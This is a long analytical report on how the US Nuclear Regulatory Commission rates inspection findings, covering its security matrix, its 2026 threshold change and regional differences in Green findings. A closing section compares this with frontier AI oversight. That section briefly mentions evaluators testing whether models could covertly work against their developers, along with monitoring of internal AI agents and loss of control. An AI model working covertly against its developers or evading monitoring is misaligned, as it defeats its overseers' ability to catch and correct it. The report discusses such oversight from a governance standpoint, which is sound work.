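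| Unattended openings | Worksheet and screen | Colours did not fit the lapse, or varied between similar cases | Flowchart that counts barriers |
| Target sets | Screen | Results were inconsistent and unpredictable | Flowchart that sends serious cases to other tools |
| Most other physical security lapses | Worksheet and screen | Staff disagreed about what to count, and the result could overstate the danger | Impact and exploitability matrix |

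The trees suited unsecured information and unattended openings because inspectors could ask the same few factual questions in every case, such as where a document was and for how long, or how many barriers stood between a tunnel and a target set.

Target set lapses were harder to rate with a flowchart. Inspectors could use it for administrative errors, such as poor records, but they went back to the general tool if the licensee had to change its protective strategy to correct the lapse. The NRC thought a single tool for every kind of target set lapse would be too complex and would duplicate the others, so the most serious cases still depended on the worksheet and the screen. The tool issued in July 2026 has no separate flowchart for target sets.

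The NRC also tried a points system for mock attacks. In its draft technical basis, a lost exercise earned the most points and a successful defence earned none. The total rose if the plant had other serious security weaknesses and fell slightly if it did not. The rating could go no higher than White after one exercise or Yellow after two, but a plant that also lost two follow-up exercises could reach Red. Two plants could therefore lose identical exercises and get different colours because of unrelated findings. The rule that every lost exercise is Green removed that difference, along with any distinction between a narrow defeat and a complete one.

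### Two disputes in 2022

Two findings in 2022 persuaded the staff that further repairs to the old tools would not be enough. In the first, as King describes it, a member of the public walked into a plant's protected area through an unlocked door in an adjacent building. Guards detected the intruder immediately and responded. Some NRC staff thought the guidance let them count related lapses that had made the main one worse, and they rated the finding White. Others counted only factors directly tied to the unlocked door and rated it Green. The staff eventually agreed on Green, after an effort that King calls disproportionate to the result.

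The second finding concerned a plant that relied on natural terrain to stop vehicles. An inspector found that the licensee had maintained this barrier poorly, so attackers could have driven a bomb past it. The NRC first rated the finding White. The old tools could not account for how difficult the weakness was to notice or how directly it affected the plant's defences. After much more work, including help from contractors, the final rating was Green.

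King considers both final colours correct, so the disputes are evidence that the tools were slow and open to interpretation, but only weak evidence that they gave wrong answers. The NRC had no independent measure to check the colours against.

The first case would probably have been quick to settle with the matrix. Guards detected the intruder at once, so the impact would not have been high, and the finding would have been Green unless its exploitability reached Level III.

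The second case could still cause an argument. If the gap in the barrier had existed for over a year (Level III) but almost nobody could have noticed it (Level I), the average would be Level II, which makes the finding White if the impact is high and Green if it is medium. Staff would no longer argue about whether to consider how hidden the gap was, but they would still have to decide whether the guards could have saved the target set after the bomb went off.

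### How the staff tested and adopted the matrix

The NRC surveyed its security inspectors in March 2023 and set up a working group that September. Inspectors had found the older figures "overly complex and open to interpretation", according to the NRC's summary of a later public meeting. The staff held six public meetings before sending their proposal to the commissioners in October 2025. Participants at the last two noticed that findings about who may enter a plant unescorted could apparently receive a higher colour than the staff intended, and the staff revised the draft.

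The staff then ran the test on 35 past findings, and only the two backup-power findings changed colour. King does not explain how the staff chose the findings from before 2024, or whether the two disputed cases from 2022 were among them.

The comparison also did not show whether the rewrite had fixed the problem that prompted it. Staff had complained that different people gave the same lapse different colours, but the test compared one set of new ratings with one set of old ones. King reports no trial in which several inspectors separately used the matrix to rate the same finding. He expects the matrix to save effort, though he says the staff could not quantify the saving.

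The staff had submitted the matrix as a significant revision that needed the commissioners' approval, but withdrew the request after the commissioners gave up their vote on such changes in January 2026. The NRC can now correct a faulty tool faster. But commissioners publish their reasons and doubts when they vote, so outsiders will have fewer such records for future rewrites.

### Why the NRC raised the threshold for a finding

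On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a broader change, raising the threshold between minor and more-than-minor lapses in every cornerstone. They also told the staff to build the threshold test into each rating procedure.

The old test consisted of general questions and a set of worked examples, such as the shift manager's forgotten hourly update. In the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff argued that inspectors could read the questions differently. They based this partly on a comparison of the agency's regional offices, which documented very different numbers of Green findings. The gap was widest in 2013, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of it.

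In 2015 the NRC gave inspectors new guidance and training, and its regions became more consistent. But it held the training only once, and the effect faded as new inspectors replaced those who had attended. The same concern came up repeatedly in surveys and evaluations between 2015 and 2023. NRC staff also cite the 2015 guidance as one reason the number of Green findings began to fall that year, so the regions seem to have become more consistent partly by documenting fewer findings.

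Differences between regions could reflect differences between plants, so it also helps to compare lapses that become apparent by affecting equipment or operations, called self-revealed findings, with those that inspectors have to find. Self-revealed findings fell by 25% to 50% over about 20 years. Inspector-identified findings fell much more sharply between 2015 and 2020, then rose more between 2021 and 2024. Pandemic restrictions on inspections explain the low point in 2020, but the fall had begun five years earlier. This suggests that the number of findings depended on how inspectors applied the test as well as on how licensees performed.

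The staff also had to reduce the burden on licensees. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear power, required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspections. An executive order of May 2025 directed the agency to cut unnecessary burdens in the ROP. The staff also noted that other federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, reserve most formal enforcement for serious, wilful or repeated violations.

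Disagreement among inspectors is a reason to write clearer criteria, but the NRC could have done that without raising the threshold for how serious a lapse must be. The argument about burden is the stronger reason for the higher threshold. In practice the two changes overlap, because an inspector can more easily check whether a pump was out of service than whether a fault might have disabled it.

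### What "actual impact" means

The staff considered options from keeping the old test to abolishing Green findings altogether. They chose to document a lapse only if it had an actual impact, which they defined separately for each cornerstone:

| Cornerstone | More than minor | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Caused an unplanned shutdown or another significant upset | Might have upset the plant in future |
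| Mitigating systems, barrier integrity | Made equipment inoperable or unavailable, or showed that nobody could presume it would work | Reduced a safety margin without calling the equipment's operability into question |
| Emergency preparedness | Harmed a risk-significant function, directly or indirectly | Had less effect |
| Radiation safety | Caused an unplanned exposure or release, broke a limit, created a realistic potential for overexposure, or defeated a barrier | Had a negligible effect on safety |
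| Security | Harmed the licensee's ability to respond to an attack, or seriously weakened access control | Had less effect |

An impact can occur without an injury or accident. A broken alarm can qualify even if no intruder came, because the licensee has lost something its defences depend on.

The final rules differ from the proposal on emergency planning. The NRC still gives a Green finding when a plant loses a function under one of the ten less significant standards, while the staff's proposed wording would apparently have made some of these lapses minor.

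The staff expected the number of published Green findings to fall, but gave no figure in their paper. The NRC can still take stronger action if a licensee commits a minor violation wilfully or fails to correct it, so the main loss is a less complete public record.

### The dissent and the commissioners' votes

The official who signed for the NRC's Region III office did not concur with the proposal, and the NRC has kept the written dissent confidential. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* gives the dissent's main point. The ROP is supposed to respond in steps as problems grow, but the staff proposed both raising the threshold and abolishing a team inspection of how licensees find and correct their own problems. The dissenter warned that small problems could then go unnoticed until they became serious.

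Marzano (2026) writes in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that most engineering findings are Green because engineering inspections look for equipment that is close to failing. Recent inspections had found poor preventive maintenance, inadequate testing and errors in design control. Such a fault is now considered minor if it has used up some of a system's safety margin but the system still works. The new test can therefore exclude the early warnings that the inspections are meant to find.

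Crowell and Marzano nevertheless voted for the new threshold, as did the other commissioners whose votes the NRC published with comments. Wright argued that telling licensees about undocumented problems and expecting timely corrections would encourage voluntary compliance (*Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Weaver expected fewer Green findings but no loss of effective oversight (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider package would "right-size our oversight program" (*NRC adopts ROP updates*, Nuclear News, 2026).

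The four commissioners objected to abolishing the team inspection. The staff had pointed out that none of the 12 White findings made under the same procedure in ten years had come from it. Crowell replied that the staff had misrepresented the inspection's purpose, which is to check whether a licensee's system for correcting problems works. He thought this check would matter more once an unknown share of lapses appeared only in licensees' own records. The commissioners kept the inspection but reduced it to once every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope.

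The Commission cut engineering inspections further than its staff had proposed. The inspections had averaged 280 hours a year at each site, and the staff proposed 175. Crowell and Marzano both wanted an inspection every year, but the final decision, issued in a memorandum by acting secretary Tomas Herrera, was 175 hours every three years, or about 58 hours a year. Inspectors will have less time to look for the design faults that may no longer count as findings.

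As a condition of his support, Marzano wanted public inspection reports to include information from the licensee's corrective action records about each violation that inspectors identify, so that later inspectors could check the repair. The staff had outlined such a step, but Herrera does not list it among the Commission's instructions. If inspectors take it, the public will still be able to see many of the lapses that no longer receive a colour.

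Crowell also asked for a first review of the threshold by the end of 2027. Herrera's memorandum sets no such deadline. It refers to the staff's general self-assessment, due in December 2028, and requires a wider assessment within two years of the final rules under the executive order.

Those reviews cannot rely on the number of Green findings, which should fall under the new test even if licensees perform no better. The NRC's older figures have the same problem. Its staff reported that findings above Green had averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than between 2000 and 2014, but acknowledged that some of the decline came from revised security thresholds. Crowell proposed a more direct check, in which staff would compare the published findings with the problems that licensees now record as minor, to see whether any of those problems had been early signs of something worse.

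## What the ratings have shown in practice

For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of the 95 operating US reactors in column 1 of the Action Matrix, the best column, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The other five (Hope Creek, South Texas 2, V.C. Summer and both units at Watts Bar) were in column 2, and none were in columns 3 to 5.

### Findings by colour since 2023

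The table adds up regional figures from the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress.

| Year | Green | White, outside security | Above Green, security | Total | Share above Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 452 | 9 | 5 | 466 | 3.0% |
| 2024 | 480 | 4 | 1 | 485 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 293 | 6 | 0 | 299 | 2.0% |
| January to June 2026 | 119 | 3 | 0 | 122 | 2.5% |
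| Whole period | 1,344 | 22 | 6 | 1,372 | 2.0% |

(The NRC's own national total for 2024 is 489, four more than its regions add up to.)

The NRC withholds the exact colours of the six security findings. Outside security, it issued no Yellow or Red finding in three and a half years.

The quarterly report does not divide the 22 White findings among emergency planning, radiation and the reactor itself, so only security can be compared with everything else. The comparison depends heavily on the year. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 57 Green security findings at power plants in 2025 and none above Green. If the quarterly total includes those 57, the other areas had 6 White findings out of 242, or 2.5%. The gap may be due to chance rather than a difference in strictness, since at a rate of 2.5%, 57 findings would include none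 above Green about a quarter of the time. In 2023 security supplied 5 of the 14 findings above Green, all in one NRC region.

Security findings made up 21% of findings above Green over the whole period and about 19% of all findings in 2025, so the old security tools do not seem to have been much more lenient than the others. The NRC replaced most of those tools in July 2026, so these figures cannot show how strict the new matrix will be.

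### What moves the number of Green findings

The total number of findings fell by 38% between 2024 and 2025, while the number above Green went from five to six. Licensees are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. In mid-2025 the NRC told inspectors to complete only the minimum number of samples in each procedure, and a government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November then stopped many inspections.

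The NRC also widened a rule that lets inspectors drop an issue if it would take a lot of work to establish whether a requirement applies and they expect the issue to be Green at most. A dropped issue never becomes a finding. The rule used to cover only doubts about a plant's licensing basis. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that it now covers doubts about the design basis and regulatory requirements too.

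Security shows the same effect. The NRC carried out 10% fewer security inspections in 2025 than in 2024 but recorded 48% fewer findings. It attributes the fall largely to fewer findings about cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and to its shift towards inspecting what matters most for risk.

The count also depends on which regional office does the inspecting. These are Green findings per operating reactor, calculated from the quarterly report:

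| Region | Reactors in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| II | 35 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| III | 22 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| IV | 18 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 4.2 |

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had noticed a similar pattern in 2013. Their analysis of NRC records found that the region with the fewest reactors and inspection hours had the most lower-level findings. That result does not fit NRC officials' suggestion that inspection hours might explain the regional differences. Findings above Green, together with the more severe violations, varied less from region to region. The NRC (2013) replied in a letter to the Senate that December, and in 2015 it gave inspectors the guidance and training that brought the regions closer together for a while.

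Region IV had the fewest reactors in 2024 but the most Green findings in total. It was also short of inspectors. The NRC's *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report* describes record turnover there, with almost 60% of the positions for inspectors stationed at plants changing hands in a year. The region's plants may have more lapses, or its staff may document more of what they see, and the counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

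Region III made 279 findings from 2023 to 2025, and all of them were Green. If each finding had an independent 2% chance of ending above Green, a run like that would happen less than 1% of the time. The run is less surprising given that Region III was singled out after the fact as the most unusual of four regions. Findings are also not fully independent, since one bad year at one plant can produce several. Still, the run is a reason to check whether the regions send similar cases to the review panel.

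### Time taken and repeatability

In 2023 the NRC finished rating 17 findings that it had first told licensees might be above Green, and three of those ratings missed the 255-day goal. It recorded 14 findings above Green that year, so a few of the 17 probably ended up Green, unless the two counts use different dates.

Two of the three delays had little to do with choosing a colour. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the licensee was slow to hand over evidence about the cause of the problem. At V.C. Summer, inspectors could not at first identify a clear performance deficiency, and then several acting senior inspectors were unavailable to review the case. A qualitative method would not have saved time in either case, because staff must establish what the licensee did wrong before they can use any of the tools. The NRC did not explain the third delay, at Columbia.

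By 2025 the timeliness measure was no longer a problem. Aird reports that it was among the 12 of 17 measures in the NRC's self-assessment that were satisfactory. The shutdown affected four of the five that fell short, and the fifth concerned vacancies among inspectors stationed at plants. The published timeliness measure does not separate calculated ratings from qualitative ones, so readers cannot tell from it which kind is quicker.

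The NRC also has a measure called "predictability and repeatability". To meet it, the documents for a rating must let an independent auditor follow the reasoning and conclude that the colour is reasonably justifiable. NRC staff audited the 17 cases from 2023 themselves and found no discrepancies. But an auditor who finds a White rating justifiable might have found Green justifiable too. To test repeatability in the usual sense, a second team would have to rate the case without knowing the first result.

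Appeals are also a weak check. The NRC ruled on only four disputed findings or violations in 2023. It upheld three and withdrew the fourth, at River Bend in Louisiana, where it planned to issue a different violation instead. Licensees have little reason to contest a Green finding because it brings no extra inspections.

### Outside reviews

The NRC's *ROP Evaluation*, a page on its website, lists 29 evaluations of the programme since 1999 under the heading of independent reviews. The agency's inspector general carried out 17 of them. The NRC describes the results as generally favourable, with suggestions for improvement. These bear most directly on the ratings:

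| Date | Reviewer | Subject | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Inspector General | Rating process | Later wrote Appendix M for findings that were hard to rate |
| September 2006 | GAO | Reactor oversight | Responded that November |
| September 2013 | GAO | Regional differences and public access to information | Replied in December, then trained inspectors in 2015 |
| February 2014 | Working group on a review that the commissioners ordered | Whole programme | Included the results in its yearly self-assessment |
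| April 2014 | Independent assessment | Whole programme | Had a working group recommend changes to how it handles weaknesses that affect several cornerstones |
| 2016 | Inspector General | Rating process for reactor safety | Issued seven responses up to March 2020 |
| 2021 | Inspector General | Screening of inspection issues | Replied in May 2021, and rewrote the threshold test in 2026 |

The 2016 audit covered reactor safety, where ratings rest mostly on calculation. None of the 29 evaluations has the rating of emergency planning, radiation or security findings as its stated subject. The inspector general did audit the security and cyber inspection programmes, but those audits were about the programmes rather than the colours given to their findings. The NRC has reviewed some of its qualitative tools itself. It held a public meeting in January 2019 on a self-assessment of the emergency planning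 procedure, and a working group of its staff designed the new security matrix.

Outsiders have given the least attention, at least by name, to the parts of the process that rely most on judgement. Secrecy partly explains this for security, but the emergency planning and radiation rules are public.

### Does White mean the same thing everywhere?

A White finding normally moves a plant to column 2, whether it concerns a pump or a siren. This is fair if the two lapses are about equally dangerous or deserve the same response for some other reason.

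SECY-99-007, the January 1999 paper that founded the programme, aimed to make oversight better reflect how much each problem mattered for safety. According to the NRC, it drew on risk models, operating experience, regulations and expert advice. The agency now applies the same colour definitions to every area, but a problem with a siren or a gate can be rated only by the wording of those definitions, not by their numerical bands.

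The expert panels that designed the radiation ratings instead set the thresholds partly by the response they thought each lapse deserved. Under this approach, a White means "worth an extra inspection". The colours are therefore consistent with the Action Matrix by design, so the Matrix cannot be used as evidence that two White lapses are equally serious.

A siren outage can be roughly converted to the NRC's risk scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has 20 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years and that one in ten releases a lot of radioactivity early. That is 2 large early releases per million reactor-years. If the sirens are out for a tenth of the year, 0.2 large early releases per million reactor-years would happen during the outage. Suppose also that the NRC blamed the sirens for the entire release, which is much too harsh because a release would do harm even with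 working sirens. On the scale for early releases, 0.2 per million reactor-years is White, but the planning-standard rules rate the same outage Yellow.

On these numbers, the emergency planning rules are stricter than a risk calculation would be. The calculation would reach Yellow only if the plant's baseline risk were more than five times higher. The rules are stricter because the NRC chose to treat the accident as certain, so a Yellow for sirens represents less calculated risk than a Yellow for a pump.

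The NRC also describes the colors differently for findings and for performance indicators. In its manual for findings, White means a minimal reduction in safety margin and Yellow a significant one. For indicators, Yellow means a minimal reduction and Red a significant one. Both findings and indicators count in the same Matrix, so a plant could reach column 3 through a loss of margin that the agency describes as minimal.

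Comparing the highest colour each tool can give is another way to test whether the scales match. The table uses the rules described in the earlier sections. The Red for emergency planning comes from the 2015 edition.

| Type of lapse | Highest colour before any harm | Highest colour after a real event or dose |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment at power | Red | Red |
| Fire protection | Red | Red |
| Transport of radioactive material | Red | Red |
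| Emergency planning | Yellow | Red |
| Large-area damage | Yellow | Red |
| Worker radiation | Green | Red |
| Physical security (matrix) | Yellow | Yellow |
| Unsecured Safeguards Information | White | White |
| Lost mock attack | Green | Does not apply |

In principle, a finding about a single pump can send a plant to column 4 even if the pump was never needed, but a security weakness that would let attackers reach a complete target set can do so only if staff evaluate it under Appendix M. The gap is widest for worker radiation, where a near miss is rated Green however close it came.

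The NRC caps some of its performance indicators in the same way. Its *Performance Indicators* gives several of them thresholds in terms of core damage frequency, and these extend to Red. The indicator for emergency drills turns Yellow below 70% and has no Red. Some reactor indicators are also capped, and according to the NRC, those for unplanned power changes and for reactor shutdowns with complications stop at White. The agency justified capping the security indicator by saying that no risk basis linked it to a plant shutdown. That is a sensible reason for a cap, but it also implies that the top of the scale is meaningful only where a calculation supports it.

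### Have the colours predicted later trouble?

None of the 17 measures in the NRC's 2023 self-assessment compares a plant's colour ratings with what happened there afterwards. They cover things like whether inspections were complete, reports were on time and documents were up to date.

It is hard to test whether findings above Green predict later problems, because the NRC acts on them. If a White finding leads to an inspection and the licensee fixes the underlying cause, the warning was correct but no further problem follows. Green findings trigger no extra oversight, so it is easier to study whether plants with many of them go on to have more serious findings.

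The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC never steps up its oversight because of Green findings, however many a plant accumulates. This rule ignores useful information if large numbers of Greens are an early warning, but the NRC is right to disregard the numbers if they mostly reflect which regional office is counting.

GAO figures for 2000 to 2012, reported by the Associated Press and carried by CBS News, offer a little evidence both for and against a link between lower-level and higher-level violations. The five plants with the most higher-level violations per reactor were Davis-Besse (14), Kewaunee (9), and Perry, Palisades and Fort Calhoun (8 each). Kewaunee and Perry were also among the plants with the most lower-level violations, with 256 each. But Wolf Creek and River Bend, with 266 and 240 lower-level violations, were not among those five. Both totals cover the same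 13 years, so they cannot show which kind of violation came first.

A better test would use the same data. GAO published lists of lower-level and higher-level findings for individual plants, along with the NRC's yearly assessments from 2001 to 2012. A researcher could check whether the number of Green findings at a plant in the first half of the period predicts findings above Green in the second half. The comparison would have to be between plants in the same region, because differences in regional habits would otherwise hide any relationship.

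For emergency planning and security, even this would only show that findings predict other findings. Real radiological emergencies and attacks are too rare to test whether findings predict them. Mock attacks and exercises are the nearest substitute. For example, the NRC has the data to check whether plants with more security findings lose more mock attacks, though it keeps the details of the findings confidential.

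### Good performance or blunt criteria

A record of 98% Green findings could mean that licensees perform well or that the criteria rarely detect poor performance. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence that doesn't depend on the ratings.

For reactor safety, the good record is probably mostly real. The NRC reports that the yearly number of accident precursors, which are events or equipment failures that could have led towards core damage, has fallen by about 60% since 2000. The average number of unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 is about half what it was in the programme's first five years, though it has risen slightly recently. Inspectors' thresholds don't affect that count. NRC staff think much of the fall in findings above Green comes from modifications that made plants less vulnerable to any single failure, which fits both trends.

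The qualitative areas have much less of this kind of evidence. Every performance indicator that went above Green in the ten years to 2024 involved an upset in the plant's operation, so the indicators for drills, radiation and security stayed Green throughout. But licensees supply the numbers, and a poor critique of a drill can inflate the drill indicator.

Mock attacks are the best independent check in security, since the NRC has chosen the scenarios and the plant's guards either hold out or they don't. The NRC's figures for ineffective exercises are:

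| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All eight findings were Green. In 2025 the guards lost 2 of 33 exercises, and in one more the attackers simulated the loss of part of a target set. These numbers are small, but they do not show the steady improvement that shutdowns do. They also show how blunt the ratings are, since a licensee that loses an exercise gets the same colour as one with a gap in its records that only just counts as a finding. *NRC’s 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings* (Tabirian, 2016) reports the same pattern for 2015, when all 26 findings from mock attacks were Green and only one of the other 108 findings at power reactors was above Green.

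The NRC could test the criteria directly by having inspectors rate a set of written cases, some of which specialists have already agreed are serious, without telling the inspectors which ones. The criteria are too blunt if inspectors rate the serious cases Green, and too vague if inspectors disagree with one another. The cases would be invented or taken from old files, so a licensee's good performance would not affect the result.

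The published counts should fall under the 2026 rules even if every plant performs as before. Staff could rate a sample of lapses from 2024 and 2025 under both the old and new rules, which would show how much of any later fall comes from the rule change.

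## What frontier AI oversight can rate a finding against today

An NRC inspector compares a lapse with a benchmark the agency set in advance, such as a planning standard, a dose limit or a number of barriers. Frontier AI developers now have legal duties in the European Union and three US states, and outside evaluators have begun to work inside their laboratories. But lawmakers, regulators and companies have set few benchmarks that would let an inspector tell a serious lapse from a trivial one.

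### Duties and inspectors

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice turns them into specific measures for the companies that sign it. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), signatories must identify, assess and reduce systemic risks and report incidents. The Code names four areas of high risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Signatories must also model these risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on what those methods are. A regulator can therefore check whether a company did the work, but has no common scale for rating how badly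 it fell short.

Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, developers must have a framework for managing severe risks and meet transparency and reporting requirements, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The California law concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An earlier text of the Illinois bill, from the Illinois General Assembly, also counts serious injuries and requires the harm to come from a single incident. Like core damage for the NRC, these definitions specify the accident to be prevented, but an inspector can't use them to judge how much closer a particular lapse brought it.

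The California and New York laws don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois requires annual audits starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. California has since passed SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that a state agency must certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. According to CIO Dive, these organisations can assess whether models comply with state law, and a companion bill creates a registry of AI auditors.

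The federal government relies on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies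 are to meet regularly to develop standards.

Embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent to the NRC's resident inspectors. A developer gives these outside researchers access to its internal systems, staff and documents. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

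Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. A report of few lapses from an evaluator with a narrow scope is weak evidence that the laboratory has few.

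| Regime | Legal force | What a check produces | Scale for a single lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding, and companies choose whether to sign the Code | Risk assessments and incident reports | None |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Binding | Published frameworks and incident reports | None |
| California SB 813 | State certifies the verifiers | An assessment of compliance with state law | Complies or does not |
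| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | A yearly audit report | None, but the auditor explains deviations |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external assessment of controls | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Agreement with each developer | Reports on the subjects in the agreement | None in common |

### What an Illinois auditor will decide

The Illinois audit comes closest to an NRC inspection report. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law and, if it did not, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. This opinion covers the developer as a whole, so it is more like a column in the NRC's Action Matrix than a colour. Two developers could both be found substantially compliant even if one had only trivial deviations and the other had left an important system unmonitored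 for a week.

Grading would be useful for the list of deviations, which law firms already describe differently. Skadden refers to "each deviation", while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* refers to "material deviations". If auditors list everything, a missing signature appears beside a missing safeguard. If they list only what is material, each auditor has to draw the line that the NRC draws between minor and more than minor. The NRC's regional offices drew that line differently for years, even though they belonged to one agency and used the same examples. Illinois auditors may work for competing firms, and they must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although OpenAI says that no standards exist for one major kind of assessment in the field.

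Auditors must also judge the developer's "internal controls", including whether it has given senior staff real authority over the work. The law does not otherwise define the term, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor can easily check whether a company has appointed someone. Deciding whether that person has enough power takes the kind of judgement used in Appendix M, but the auditor has no list of attributes to guide it.

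The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The NRC withholds many security findings from the public, but its staff can read them, so they were able to test the security matrix on old findings. Illinois officials may not be able to run such a test with redacted reports. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the evidence for a later comparison should survive.

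According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The NRC, by contrast, does not add up repeated small lapses when it rates a finding.

### Scales for incidents, flaws and models

Most severity scales in use for AI measure harm from an incident. Illinois has a simple two-step scale, under which a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, also has severity scales. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Dixon and Frase for standard incident reports that would record the nature and severity of the harm, technical data,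 and who was affected.

AI incident databases differ in which events they count, even before anyone rates severity. The AI Incident Database includes near misses. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could cause harm, but only if they become public. A safeguard failure that happens inside a laboratory and hurts nobody could therefore appear in neither, although an inspector would want to rate it.

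Ratings based on harm also depend on luck. If two developers leave the same kind of system unguarded and an attacker finds only one of the systems, only that developer has a serious incident. The NRC accepts this role for luck when it rates findings on worker radiation exposure but not on unsecured documents, so an AI regulator would have to decide whether to accept it.

EU financial regulation offers a more exact model. Under its digital resilience rules, firms use numerical thresholds to decide whether a technology incident is material, and they combine incidents that share a root cause. An AI regulator could combine incidents in the same way to catch a developer whose many small incidents all come from one missing control. The NRC reaches a similar result only when an inspector can show that one programme fault explains several errors.

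Security specialists rate the severity of individual software vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which now has an AI version. An auditor could use CVSS to rate a flaw in the software that isolates a model from the internet. But CVSS doesn't cover a developer's failure to monitor its agents or run a required test, because these aren't software vulnerabilities. Jackson and colleagues add that such cyber frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable abilities and leave out AI systems that act as attackers.

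In their safety frameworks, AI developers set capability thresholds and promise stronger measures, such as tighter information security or a pause in deployment, when a model reaches one. A threshold describes the model rather than any failure by the company, much as an emergency class describes an accident rather than the crew's response. It could still be half of a rating, with the company's failure as the other half. The NRC rates a faulty radiation monitor by the class of emergency that the fault would have hidden, and a regulator could likewise rate the same monitoring failure more severely for a more dangerous model. Thresholds would then have to mean the same thing at every company, but each developer writes its own, often in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (a real increase in someone's ability to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon). Jackson and colleagues consider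 such phrases too vague to enforce consistently.

### The inputs that each NRC method needs

| NRC method | Input | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning standards | Binding list of functions | Duties to have a framework, and the accord's voluntary layers |
| Radiation dose limits | Measured limit linked to harm | Deadlines for reports, and benchmark scores with no clear link to harm |
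| Security matrix | Defined attacker | Research scenarios, best developed for cyberattacks |
| Count for unattended openings | Agreed barriers | Layers of protection that a developer describes itself |
| Appendix M | Panel with agreed attributes | Company committees and embedded evaluators |

A list of functions would be the easiest input to create. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that evaluators cover at least three areas: monitoring of AI agents inside the company, security controls and permissions for those agents, and model alignment. A regulator could adopt these as its first standards and write examples of a lost and a degraded function for each. For instance, monitoring might count as lost if nobody would have learned of an agent's attack until it was over, and degraded if an alert would have come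 late.

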